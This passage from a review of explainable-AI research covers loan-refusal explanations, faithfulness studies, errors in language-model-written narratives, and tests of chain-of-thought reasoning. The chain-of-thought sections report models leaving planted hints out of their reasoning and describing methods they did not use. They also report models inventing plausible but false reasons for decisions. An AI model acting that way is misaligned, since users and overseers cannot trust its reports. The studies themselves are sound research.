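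4. It shows the SHAP chart, where missed payments have the longest bar, and explains why this chart is suitable.

If the curve had been enough to answer the question, the system would have skipped the last two steps. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and words the replies, but ordinary software calculates the charts. The researchers checked 100 questions from their experiment and found that GPT-5.1 had chosen the right tool for 83.

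The experiment had 316 participants in six groups. Half the groups worked with SHAP charts and half with ICE curves. For each kind of explanation, one group had only the explanation and a short note about it, another had a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and another had the full system. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the questions were answerable from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

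| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, SHAP chart | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| All ten, ICE curves | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| Six unanswerable, SHAP chart | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Six unanswerable, ICE curves | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Participants who had only the ICE curves recognised an unanswerable question about one time in six. With the full system, participants did so three times in five. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation, so participants weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often regardless of the question.

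The overall figures for the SHAP chart, 49.3 and 76.0 per cent, don't quite match the separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which imply totals of about 44 and 72 per cent. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

Some of that improvement may come from practice. Only the chatbot groups spent time looking for the limits of the explanation, with sample questions to help them. They took about 16 minutes over the whole study, compared with 10 for the others. The stored descriptions also covered mistakes the researchers had seen in the interviews, and the test used much the same questions. A group that spent the same time reading a page of common mistakes would have been a useful comparison.

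The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Adding the second explanation raised recognition of unanswerable questions by another 16 points for SHAP charts and 26 for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two explanations helps people see what each is for. That is plausible, but contrast alone can't be enough, because participants had plenty of it on the dashboard. People also seem to need the mismatch pointed out to them.

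A lender might still be reluctant to mention the SHAP chart's limits, because participants who learned them but got no second explanation rightly rated the chart lower on whether it gave enough detail than people who had seen only the chart. Ratings of how easy the explanations were hardly changed, so a developer who asked only about ease would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

Günther and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no conversation. Their "explanation cards" print the limits alongside the explanation, and the provider, who has access to the model, has to work out what they are. One card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It adds that this will work only if they don't also open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. For the refused applicant here, a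 card could read:

> We refused your loan. You would qualify with an income of 68,000, as long as your debt stays at or below 35 per cent and you miss no more payments. Your missed payments lowered your score more than your income did.

This is over three times as long as the original explanation, and it covers only two of the mistakes a reader might make. Xuan and colleagues prefer to state a limit when a question makes it relevant, because readers of a full list would have to work out which items applied to them. But someone who is sure that income was the main reason may never ask. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested their cards on readers, so it isn't clear which approach would work better for a refusal letter.

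### Completeness and length

If people fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, leaving fewer gaps might help. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied this with a system that recommended songs. They used two terms from logic, soundness and completeness, to describe explanations. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). "We refused your loan because you missed two payments" is sound if it is true, but it is far from complete.

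The music recommendation system picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to their recommendations and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. Each of four groups had a different explanation on paper. The researchers made some explanations less sound by describing a simpler model than the real one, which for one group was a tree with a single feature. They made some less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out a flow chart of the whole process.

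Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding of the system by counting correct statements and subtracting incorrect ones. People who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores. The two groups that received less complete explanations did worst, even though one group's explanations were fully sound. The researchers had expected a medium amount of detail to work best, but most people who received it had some of the lowest scores.

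With four or five people in each group, this result gives reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always better, but it doesn't measure how much detail helps. Even the people with complete explanations overlooked what was in them. Readers can also fail to realise that an explanation is complete. One sheet listed every feature the system used, yet all 17 participants at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

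Longer explanations also have drawbacks. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* mentions this study alongside the apartment experiments, where people who saw all eight of a model's weights were the worst at predicting its output. In the disease experiment, the model itself was the most complete explanation, and participants judged only half of the statements about it correctly. The music listeners may have done better because they spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them for reasons, which is more attention than most people would give a refusal letter.

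Revealing the detail gradually may help. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people read about the data behind a tool that recommends property and then wrote a critique of the tool. Detailed explanations that people could open step by step led to the best critiques and took about as much mental effort as summaries. The same detail shown all at once was not consistently better than a summary. People still preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them. Only about eight people saw each version, but the result fits the chatbot trial, where participants also got extra information when they had a use for it.

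The second step of the argument, from comprehending an explanation to understanding the result, therefore requires that the explanation answer the reader's question and that the reader notice when it doesn't. Noticing matters even when a lender is willing to provide more information. An applicant who realizes that the sentence about income doesn't show which reason for the refusal mattered most can ask for the chart. If they assume that income mattered most, they will probably spend the next year trying to earn more, when paying two bills on time would have raised their score more.

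## Whether a readable explanation is true of the model

The readers in those experiments drew false conclusions from accurate explanations. An explanation can also be false itself, and then even a reader who comprehends it perfectly gets a wrong idea of the model. Suppose that the lender writes:

> You were refused mainly because of your debt.

Debt accounts for only two of the 14.5 points by which the applicant scored below the average applicant. Yet the sentence is short, plain and easy to believe, since lenders often refuse people because of their debts.

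Faithfulness, which some researchers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. It is independent of readability. "You were refused mainly because of your missed payments" is about as easy to read as the sentence about debt, and it is true. A printout of every number in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. The applicant can't tell from the letter's wording whether it is faithful. Someone has to compare it with the model, which is easy with the loan equation. Cutting the applicant's debt to the average would raise the score from 41 to 43, whereas doing the same with missed payments would raise it to 48.5.

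An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. If a hospital's model has learned to treat the make of the scanner as a sign of disease, a faithful explanation will include the scanner. A faithful explanation can also omit something that affected the decision at an earlier stage. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, whose features included the grade the lender had already given each loan. A past default ranked only 16th of the model's 17 features because, they argue, the grade already reflected it. A refusal letter that gave the grade as the reason would be accurate about the model, but the applicant would not learn from it that the old default had lowered the grade.

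### Approximations that disagree

An explanation that shows the whole of a small model can't misdescribe it, but the simpler explanations that software produces for larger models can. The made-up heart-disease model from the previous section shows how. Suppose that a developer summarises it with a formula that starts at 25 per cent, adds 20 points for older patients and adds 40 for chest pain on exercise. No other formula of this simple kind fits the model's four predictions more closely:

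| Patient | Model | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no chest pain | 10% | 25% |
| Younger, chest pain | 80% | 65% |
| Older, no chest pain | 60% | 45% |
| Older, chest pain | 70% | 85% |

Like the model, the formula predicts higher risk on average for older patients and for patients with chest pain. But among patients with chest pain, the formula predicts higher risk for the older ones, while the model predicts higher risk for the younger ones. A doctor who read the formula correctly and trusted it would be wrong about how the model ranks these patients.

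LIME, a widely used method, makes a similar approximation around a single case. It alters the case slightly many times, records the model's predictions and fits a simple formula to them. Pratama and Tseng ran LIME and SHAP on their loan model and ranked the features by overall importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature ranked 11th under SHAP. Some of the difference may come from the samples, which were 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. But LIME measures the effect of slight changes, while SHAP measures the difference from the average, so "the main reason" for a refusal has no definite meaning unless the lender explains how it measured importance, and few refusal letters would include that explanation.

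### Errors in generated prose

A language model that turns the scores into prose can introduce further errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* measured how often this happens. Five language models each explained unfavourable predictions for the same 400 people, 100 from each of four datasets about loans, employment, school and law-school admission. The language models had each person's data and the SHAP values of the three most important features. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared these claims with the original data. They also checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

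The table gives the percentage of claims that were right about a feature's value, about whether it helped or hurt the person, and about its rank among the three:

| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank | Direction, refused loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
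| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

The more expensive models did much better, and today's strongest models would probably do better still, but a lender that has to explain thousands of decisions may be tempted to use a cheap one. Even a small error rate adds up, because each explanation covers three features. If 2 per cent of the directions are wrong, between 2 and 6 per cent of refused applicants will read at least one reason that is the reverse of the truth.

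The researchers call the most common kind of error a "plausible falsehood". In 86 per cent of the errors about direction, the explanation presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. For example, the loan model counted having no checking account in an applicant's favour, the opposite of what most people would expect. GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed its explanation might open an account and make the next prediction worse.

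One of the two causes the researchers identify is that the language model's expectations override the data. The employment model treated one to five years of experience as favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so this error affected women more. GPT-4o mini correctly told only 37 per cent of women whether the most important feature counted for or against them, compared with 70 per cent of men. Hiding people's sex from GPT-4o mini would not solve the problem, because the error depends on their experience.

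The other cause is that the language model generates reasons to justify the decision. For a third of the students, the three most important features all pointed towards passing, although the predictive model had predicted that they would fail. Two of the language models then presented strengths as weaknesses. Students who had never failed a class read that their record showed "challenges in the past".

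Pratama and Tseng describe a loan case with the same problem. A 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and their model estimated the risk of default at 94 per cent. Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and plans for the money. But according to the SHAP and LIME scores, the applicant's age, income and plans had all lowered the risk. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk about three times as much as any other feature and was probably the easiest thing for the applicant to change.

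Pratama and Tseng attribute the error to Phi-2's prior beliefs about credit, such as that a high income is good, but that belief would have led to the right answer about income. A tendency to turn every fact into a reason for the decision seems to explain the error better. They acknowledge that a single case can't show how often such errors occur. Phi-2 is also far weaker than current language models.

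They recommend checking automatically, before anyone sees the text, that every feature it names was in the list supplied, that it gives the direction of each feature's effect correctly, and that it includes the most important feature. If the text fails, the lender can send a fixed template instead. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* makes similar checks and returns the errors with corrections for a rewrite. These checks are sensible, but they compare the text only with the scores, so text that passes them all will still misrepresent the model if the scores do.

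### How faithful an explanation needs to be

Developers often score explanation methods for faithfulness by computer and assume that a higher score means better understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, 134 of whom had no technical background. Participants looked at wavy lines on a chart and predicted whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B.

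There was no AI, so the researchers knew the exact rule. They had added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) to one stretch covering 15 per cent of each line. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, which made the important stretch hard to find by eye. A heatmap showed which stretch had supposedly decided the class. Participants still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

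One group saw the heatmap in the right place, and for the other three the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the stretch that mattered. Everyone had 20 training trials, in which they were shown the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average score in the test | Described the rule correctly |
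|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants with 70 or 55 per cent correct heatmaps did clearly worse than those with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points but data compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that once correctness falls below a threshold somewhere above 70 per cent, further errors do no more harm. But scores at 70 per cent were already close to guessing, so they had little room to fall further.

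A heatmap can be 70 per cent correct and still almost useless, possibly because a highlight that begins halfway up a peak makes the peak look like a slope. Many participants did think that the AI was using something other than the peak, such as the line's overall trend.

Individual scores varied widely around these averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent of the test right, while many of the others stayed near 50 per cent. With 70 or 55 per cent correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 75 per cent. The less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than only lowering everyone's score slightly. Faithful explanations gave people a chance to understand the AI, but more than half of those who saw them still scored below 80 per cent.

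Of the 23 people who did well, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to put the rule into words, since a wavy line is hard to describe. Speith and colleagues distinguish this ability to predict from the ability to explain.

Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Even though the other groups were nearly guessing, 40 per cent agreed with 70 per cent correct heatmaps, and 37 per cent agreed with 55 per cent correct heatmaps. The ratings tracked performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. So a reader's feeling of understanding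 is at best weak evidence of actual understanding, and almost no evidence unless the reader already knows that the explanation is faithful.

The task was artificial, and moving a heatmap sideways is a different kind of error from attributing a result to the wrong feature. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. But the researchers set the level of faithfulness themselves and kept the heatmaps otherwise alike, so the experiment is much better evidence of the effect of faithfulness than a comparison between existing methods would be.

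### The reasoning text of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may seem to avoid the problems of explanations made after the fact, because the model draws on it to produce the answer. It is also in ordinary language, so a lay reader can try to follow it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it is not enough to explain the model by itself. They consider reasoning text faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. They break this standard down into four conditions:

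- Each step makes a difference to the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the result.
- The answer actually depends on the reasoning, which is not just a justification for an answer that the model had already settled on.
- The text leaves out nothing that was critical to the answer.
- The reasoning is sound, although Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning would not be.

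A readable explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly gives the long side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and gets the right answer. It can't have got there by following the steps as written. Researchers also looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations, but when they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

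Text that is useful to a model may also be hard for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, started with the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, on questions about the timing of events. They had GPT-4o mini write a summary of under 100 words and a separate explanation of the answer. A fourth kind of text came from a program that picked out the relevant facts. The researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of text and had 25 people rate each kind, from 1 to 5:

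| Text | "I could follow each step" | No major gaps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Program's steps | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's own text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people found that text the hardest to follow. The program's steps were the easiest to follow and produced some of the least accurate models. The text that helps models most can therefore be quite different from the text that people find easiest to follow. The experiment doesn't show whether R1's text is faithful, because training a model on a text doesn't test how R1 reached its answers.

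People rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the full text, although a summary of under 100 words has to leave out most of a long text. They probably judged coherence, which is all a reader can judge without seeing the original. A smooth summary can therefore seem more complete because readers can't see what it omits.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, a summary of that text, and the explanation that a user finally sees. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may omit the places where the model hesitated or corrected itself, making the reasoning look more confident than it was. GPT-4o mini wrote its summaries from R1's text, without access to R1's computation.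 If that text left out the real reason for an answer, even a perfect summary would omit it.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind separately measure two other properties of reasoning text, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, which is close to what other researchers call readability. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A text can have full coverage without being legible, such as a complete proof in a language the user can't read, or it can be legible but skip the main step.

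Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models on hard exam questions and puzzles that the models had answered correctly. Legibility ranged from 97 to nearly 100 per cent and coverage from 95 to 99 per cent. R1 scored 99 per cent for legibility, which is hard to reconcile with the poor ratings from Bhambri and colleagues' participants. The two studies used different questions and different standards. The grader in the Emmons study was a language model, and its grading ignored length and false starts, which probably put off many human readers. Emmons and colleagues also stress that neither legibility nor coverage is the same as faithfulness. A text can contain everything needed to reach an answer even if the model reached it some other way, as when a model says it carried the one but added the numbers differently.

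In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can tell how the sentences in a model's written reasoning depend on one another. They took reasoning by two models about simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had this effect. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

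This test is strict, and it partly concerns wording. In one example, the sentence whose deletion changed what the model wrote next was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". A reader could reasonably ignore that sentence and still follow the arithmetic. The experiment shows that people can't see how the model uses its text, but they may still understand the argument in it.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

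Researchers usually test whether reasoning text is complete by adding a misleading clue, such as a professor's opinion, to a multiple-choice question and looking for cases in which the model changes its answer to match. Since the clue affected the answer, a complete account should mention it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue only about 25 per cent of the time and R1 about 39 per cent.

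*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the models' reasoning with the answers that users see, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong hint. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 32.4 per cent they appeared in both, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. Most lay readers look only at the answer, so they would usually miss the hint even when the reasoning mentioned it.

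These figures depend heavily on how researchers count. Young searched for words such as "professor" and "expert", but a model can mention a professor without admitting that it relied on one, or admit this in other words. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that apparent differences between models can come from differences between the tools used to judge them. Young reports that the choice of tool alone can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The results are good evidence that omissions are common, but they don't justify much confidence in any single percentage.

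Planted hints are also unlike ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the user's message. In 26 of 30 attempts, the language model Gemma misstated what a piece of code did. The code took two numbers called "max" and "min" but could return results above "max". When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts. They also found ordinary cases in which a model's reasoning did not reveal the real cause. Many of the explanations their investigations produced were convincing but probably partly wrong, so they relied only on whether an edit changed the behaviour. The same test would expose the lender's sentence about debt.

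A lender could also let a language model make the decision and ask it for its reasons. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examined language models that classified financial data. Some reported that a feature had a positive effect when its measured effect was strongly negative. The researchers suggest that the models based their reports on what the features' names usually imply. If so, an applicant would find the model's explanation believable because it described how lending normally works, even if the model had decided differently.

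### Usefulness without full faithfulness

Defenders of reasoning text reply that it can be useful without being fully faithful. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They say that text that omits a shortcut may still inform readers about the rest of the reasoning, and they want developers to keep using reasoning text for communication. Emmons and colleagues add that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve sufficiently hard problems, so the text can't just be added afterward. This suggests that planted hints may be an unusually severe test, because copying a hint takes hardly any reasoning.

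How much a readable explanation helps depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether a proof is correct can check each line, and it doesn't matter whether the model found the proof that way. But an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know why the model refused it, and a sensible argument for refusal doesn't answer that question if the model's decision was based on something else.

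In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make reasoning text easier to check by having the language model divide its solution into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and result. Users can click on a step to see which earlier steps it relies on, and can correct a mistake without starting again. The text is about three times as long as ordinary reasoning.

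In an experiment, 80 people judged solutions to four maths problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. Those who saw the separate steps rated the system easier to use (6.09 out of 7, compared with 5.69 from those who saw ordinary reasoning) and more useful. But they judged 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure. A better version might help people find more mistakes in the maths, but a step can be correct and easy to check even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

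## What people learn from explanations

Learning a task is different from learning how a model behaves. A student who checks a correct solution to a maths problem can learn some maths from it, even if the model found its answer in another way. Suppose the lender hires a trainee to assess applications and gives them the loan equation to study. If the trainee can then work out any applicant's score, they have learned how the model behaves, which is what forward simulation tests. Learning the task would mean getting better at telling which applicants will repay.

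People who understand a model often also understand what it predicts, but not when the model is wrong. If the model's equation underrates the danger of heavy debt, a trainee who has learned it perfectly will underrate that danger too.

### The rules of MYCIN

The question of what people learn from a program's reasons is older than XAI. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, which identified the likely cause of a serious bacterial infection and recommended antibiotics. As an expert system, it used rules that people wrote by hand from what specialists told them. It had several hundred of these if-then rules and could display them in English. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, built a program that used the rules to teach medical students.

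Clancey found that the rules left out much of what a student needs. For example, one rule bars tetracycline for children under eight. Any student can read it, but it doesn't explain that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. Without that reason, students have to memorise the age and can't judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify an exception.

The strategy behind the rules was also missing. One rule about meningitis checks the patient's age before it checks for alcoholism. The order saves a doctor from asking whether a small child drinks, but a student can't tell that from the rule. Students also couldn't see how an experienced doctor decides which disease to consider first. In the early 1980s, Clancey said a teaching program would have to add the medical reasons for each rule, the way diseases fall into larger groups, and the strategy for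 working through a case. In a later program, NEOMYCIN, he wrote the strategy out separately, as general rules that apply to any disease.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) summarises Clancey's doubt about whether a uniform list of if-then associations can hold expert knowledge once other people modify the rules or teach with them. Clancey argued mainly from an analysis of the rules, so his work doesn't show how much the additions would raise a student's marks. But the gap he described is easy to find elsewhere. For example, the lender's trainee can read that each missed payment subtracts five points and still not know whether to make an exception for someone who missed a payment while in hospital.

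### Measuring what an explanation teaches

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, made teaching part of the definition of success. In 1988, he distinguished three grades of machine learning:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than people who only studied the data.

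A program can reach the second grade even if nobody learns anything from the rules it prints. The third grade requires an experiment on people, and Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt at one before their own.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the third grade into a measure:

explanatory effect = mean score with the machine's explanation − mean score from examples alone

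Researchers can measure what people learn from an explanation by comparing a group that gets it with a group that doesn't. Both groups study for a short time, put the material away, and then answer new questions. In an invented example, two groups of trainees study the same ten past loans, and one group also gets an explanation from the lender's model. Both then judge 20 other loans whose outcomes the lender knows. The trainees with the explanation get 15 right on average (75 per cent) and the others get 12 (60 per cent), so the explanation's effect is +15 percentage points. If a different explanation led to an average of 11 right answers (55 per cent), its effect would be −5 points, and it would count as harmful even though those trainees still did better than chance.

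The comparison with examples alone is important because people learn from examples anyway. A researcher who tested only the group given explanations, before and after, would attribute to the explanations everything the group had learned from the ten example loans. Putting the material away before the test also matters, because trainees who still have the rules in front of them may only be looking up the answers.

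The measure compares people's answers with the truth, not with the model's output, so a clear and faithful explanation of a bad model could have a negative effect. In the experiments on rules, the researchers avoided this problem by using tasks that the machine had learned correctly. This gave the explanations a better chance of helping people than they would often have in practice.

### A rule that examples did not teach

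Muggleton and colleagues reported the first positive result. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. Their program learned the relation "grandparent", in which X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents. Because people already know what a grandparent is, the researchers disguised the family tree as invented chemistry, keeping the pattern of links but using unfamiliar names.

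Muggleton and colleagues found that people who saw the program's rule could apply it correctly to new cases, while people who studied only the examples couldn't work it out. They conclude that some relations are hard to discover but easy to understand once stated. This is a good reason to expect explanations to teach, at least when the rule is short and the pattern is hard to see.

In another of their experiments, 78 students with some training in logic programming answered questions about rules for family relations. Each rule defined a relation called only "p", and students also had to say what "p" meant. For the rule that defined an ancestor, the 32 students who recognised it averaged 5.75 correct answers out of 7, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who gave a wrong name. Better students would probably do better at both tasks, so this doesn't prove that recognising the relation helped. But in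 a pilot study, some students wrote names next to the rules before anyone asked them to, presumably because it made the questions easier. Like Clancey's medical students, they may have needed to connect the rule to something they already knew.

### Explanations that helped and harmed

Ai and colleagues then tried to teach people the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, since each winning set matches a row, column or diagonal.

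A program learned how the first player can win from positions one, two or three moves from victory. Its rules rely on pairs, where a player holds two territories of a winning set and the third is still free. Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on nine more, and then answered another 15. Everyone found out after each practice question which move was right. Half also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on the program's rules.

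The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 58 whose first scores were near the average, with 29 in each group:

| Distance from winning | The program's strategy | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make the winning move | No significant difference |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better play (p = 0.028) |
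| Three moves | Make one pair, wait for the opponent to block it, then make two | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The two-move strategy works because the opponent can block only one pair. The three-move strategy is also correct and was explained in the same style, but people played worse after reading the explanation.

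The researchers had previously run three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. They suspect that the adults already played too well to improve and that the school pupils in one of the trials were overwhelmed. Changing the game was sensible, but the positive result therefore comes from material chosen to leave room for improvement.

Some participants also described their strategy in writing, but none gave a good description of a three-move win. Mechanical Turk participants who had seen explanations gave 37 answers about two-move wins, and only two were good. The software mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what participants knew.

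### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if it contains too much to learn, and it does no good unless applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules.

The first limit depends on the number of rule sets that a learner might have to tell apart:

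limit = mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

Here, *n* is the number of rules that a group of people can take in, *m* is the number of templates that a rule can follow, *p* is the number of basic concepts, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in one rule. The Island Game has four templates, two concepts (a move and a pair) and at most two conditions, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible rule sets by 4 × 2³ = 32. Ai and colleagues estimated from the written answers that the Mechanical Turk participants could take in two rules and that a group of students could take in four. The limit is therefore 32² = 1,024 for the Mechanical Turk participants and 32⁴, or about a million, for the students. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion, and exceeds both limits.

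Nobody considers a million rule sets while reading, so the totals are only a rough guide to how quickly the difficulty grows. The harm presumably comes from learning only part of the strategy. For example, a player who remembers "make a pair" but not what to do after the block might miss a better move.

For the second limit, Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person has to keep in mind while working out a move. Looking for two pairs is a shortcut because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply and every answer to it. The explanation of a one-move win offers no shortcut, since anyone who knows the rules would look for the winning move anyway.

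The window fits all three results in the table, but this is a weak test because the researchers estimated the first limit from the experiment it is supposed to explain. Three kinds of position also can't show where the limits lie.

### Teaching in sequence

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) later tested the second limit with a prediction made in advance. They asked people to arrange fruits by weight using only a balance scale. In the merging task, participants combined two rows already in order. In the sorting task, they started with six to ten fruits in no order. Merge sort, an efficient method, solves the sorting task by repeated merging, first combining single fruits into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on.

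The researchers analysed data from 79 people in four groups. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first. Within each order, only one group saw explanations of merging. The program's rules for merging were no easier to apply than the basic method, so the researchers predicted that explaining them wouldn't help people merge.

The explanations had no significant benefit, which is consistent with the window's prediction. But this is weak evidence, because experiments with 79 people often miss small effects. The researchers had also expected the explanations to improve sorting scores, but found no significant effect.

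People who learned merging first scored significantly higher on sorting than those who learned sorting first (p = 0.001), with or without explanations. Forgetting is a possible confound, because everyone took the sorting test at the end, and those who learned sorting first had a lesson on merging in between. The result still fits Clancey's view that a list of correct rules is not enough to make a lesson.

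According to the paper's abstract, the explanations also helped people adopt better strategies. This claim is based on which comparisons people made with the scale. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quick sort, another efficient method, rose from 7 to 13 of 20. Their quick-sort answers also scored higher than their other answers. In the group that had the same lessons without explanations, the number who used merge sort rose from 2 to 9 of 20. So the group that moved towards merge sort was the one that had not read the explanations of merging. The groups may have learned different things, but their scores are not evidence that people learned more with the explanations.

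### Explanations written by language models

In all these experiments, people had to write or adapt the explanations by hand for each new task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this. A program learned rules for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, two language models put the rules into English, and a third turned their accounts into an explanation for people without a technical background. Other language models scored the results.

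The strategy was to choose the test expected to give the most information. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of eight gates, a test that shows which group of four contains it gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no test can provide. A test that separates one gate from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average, because it will probably leave seven gates that could be faulty.

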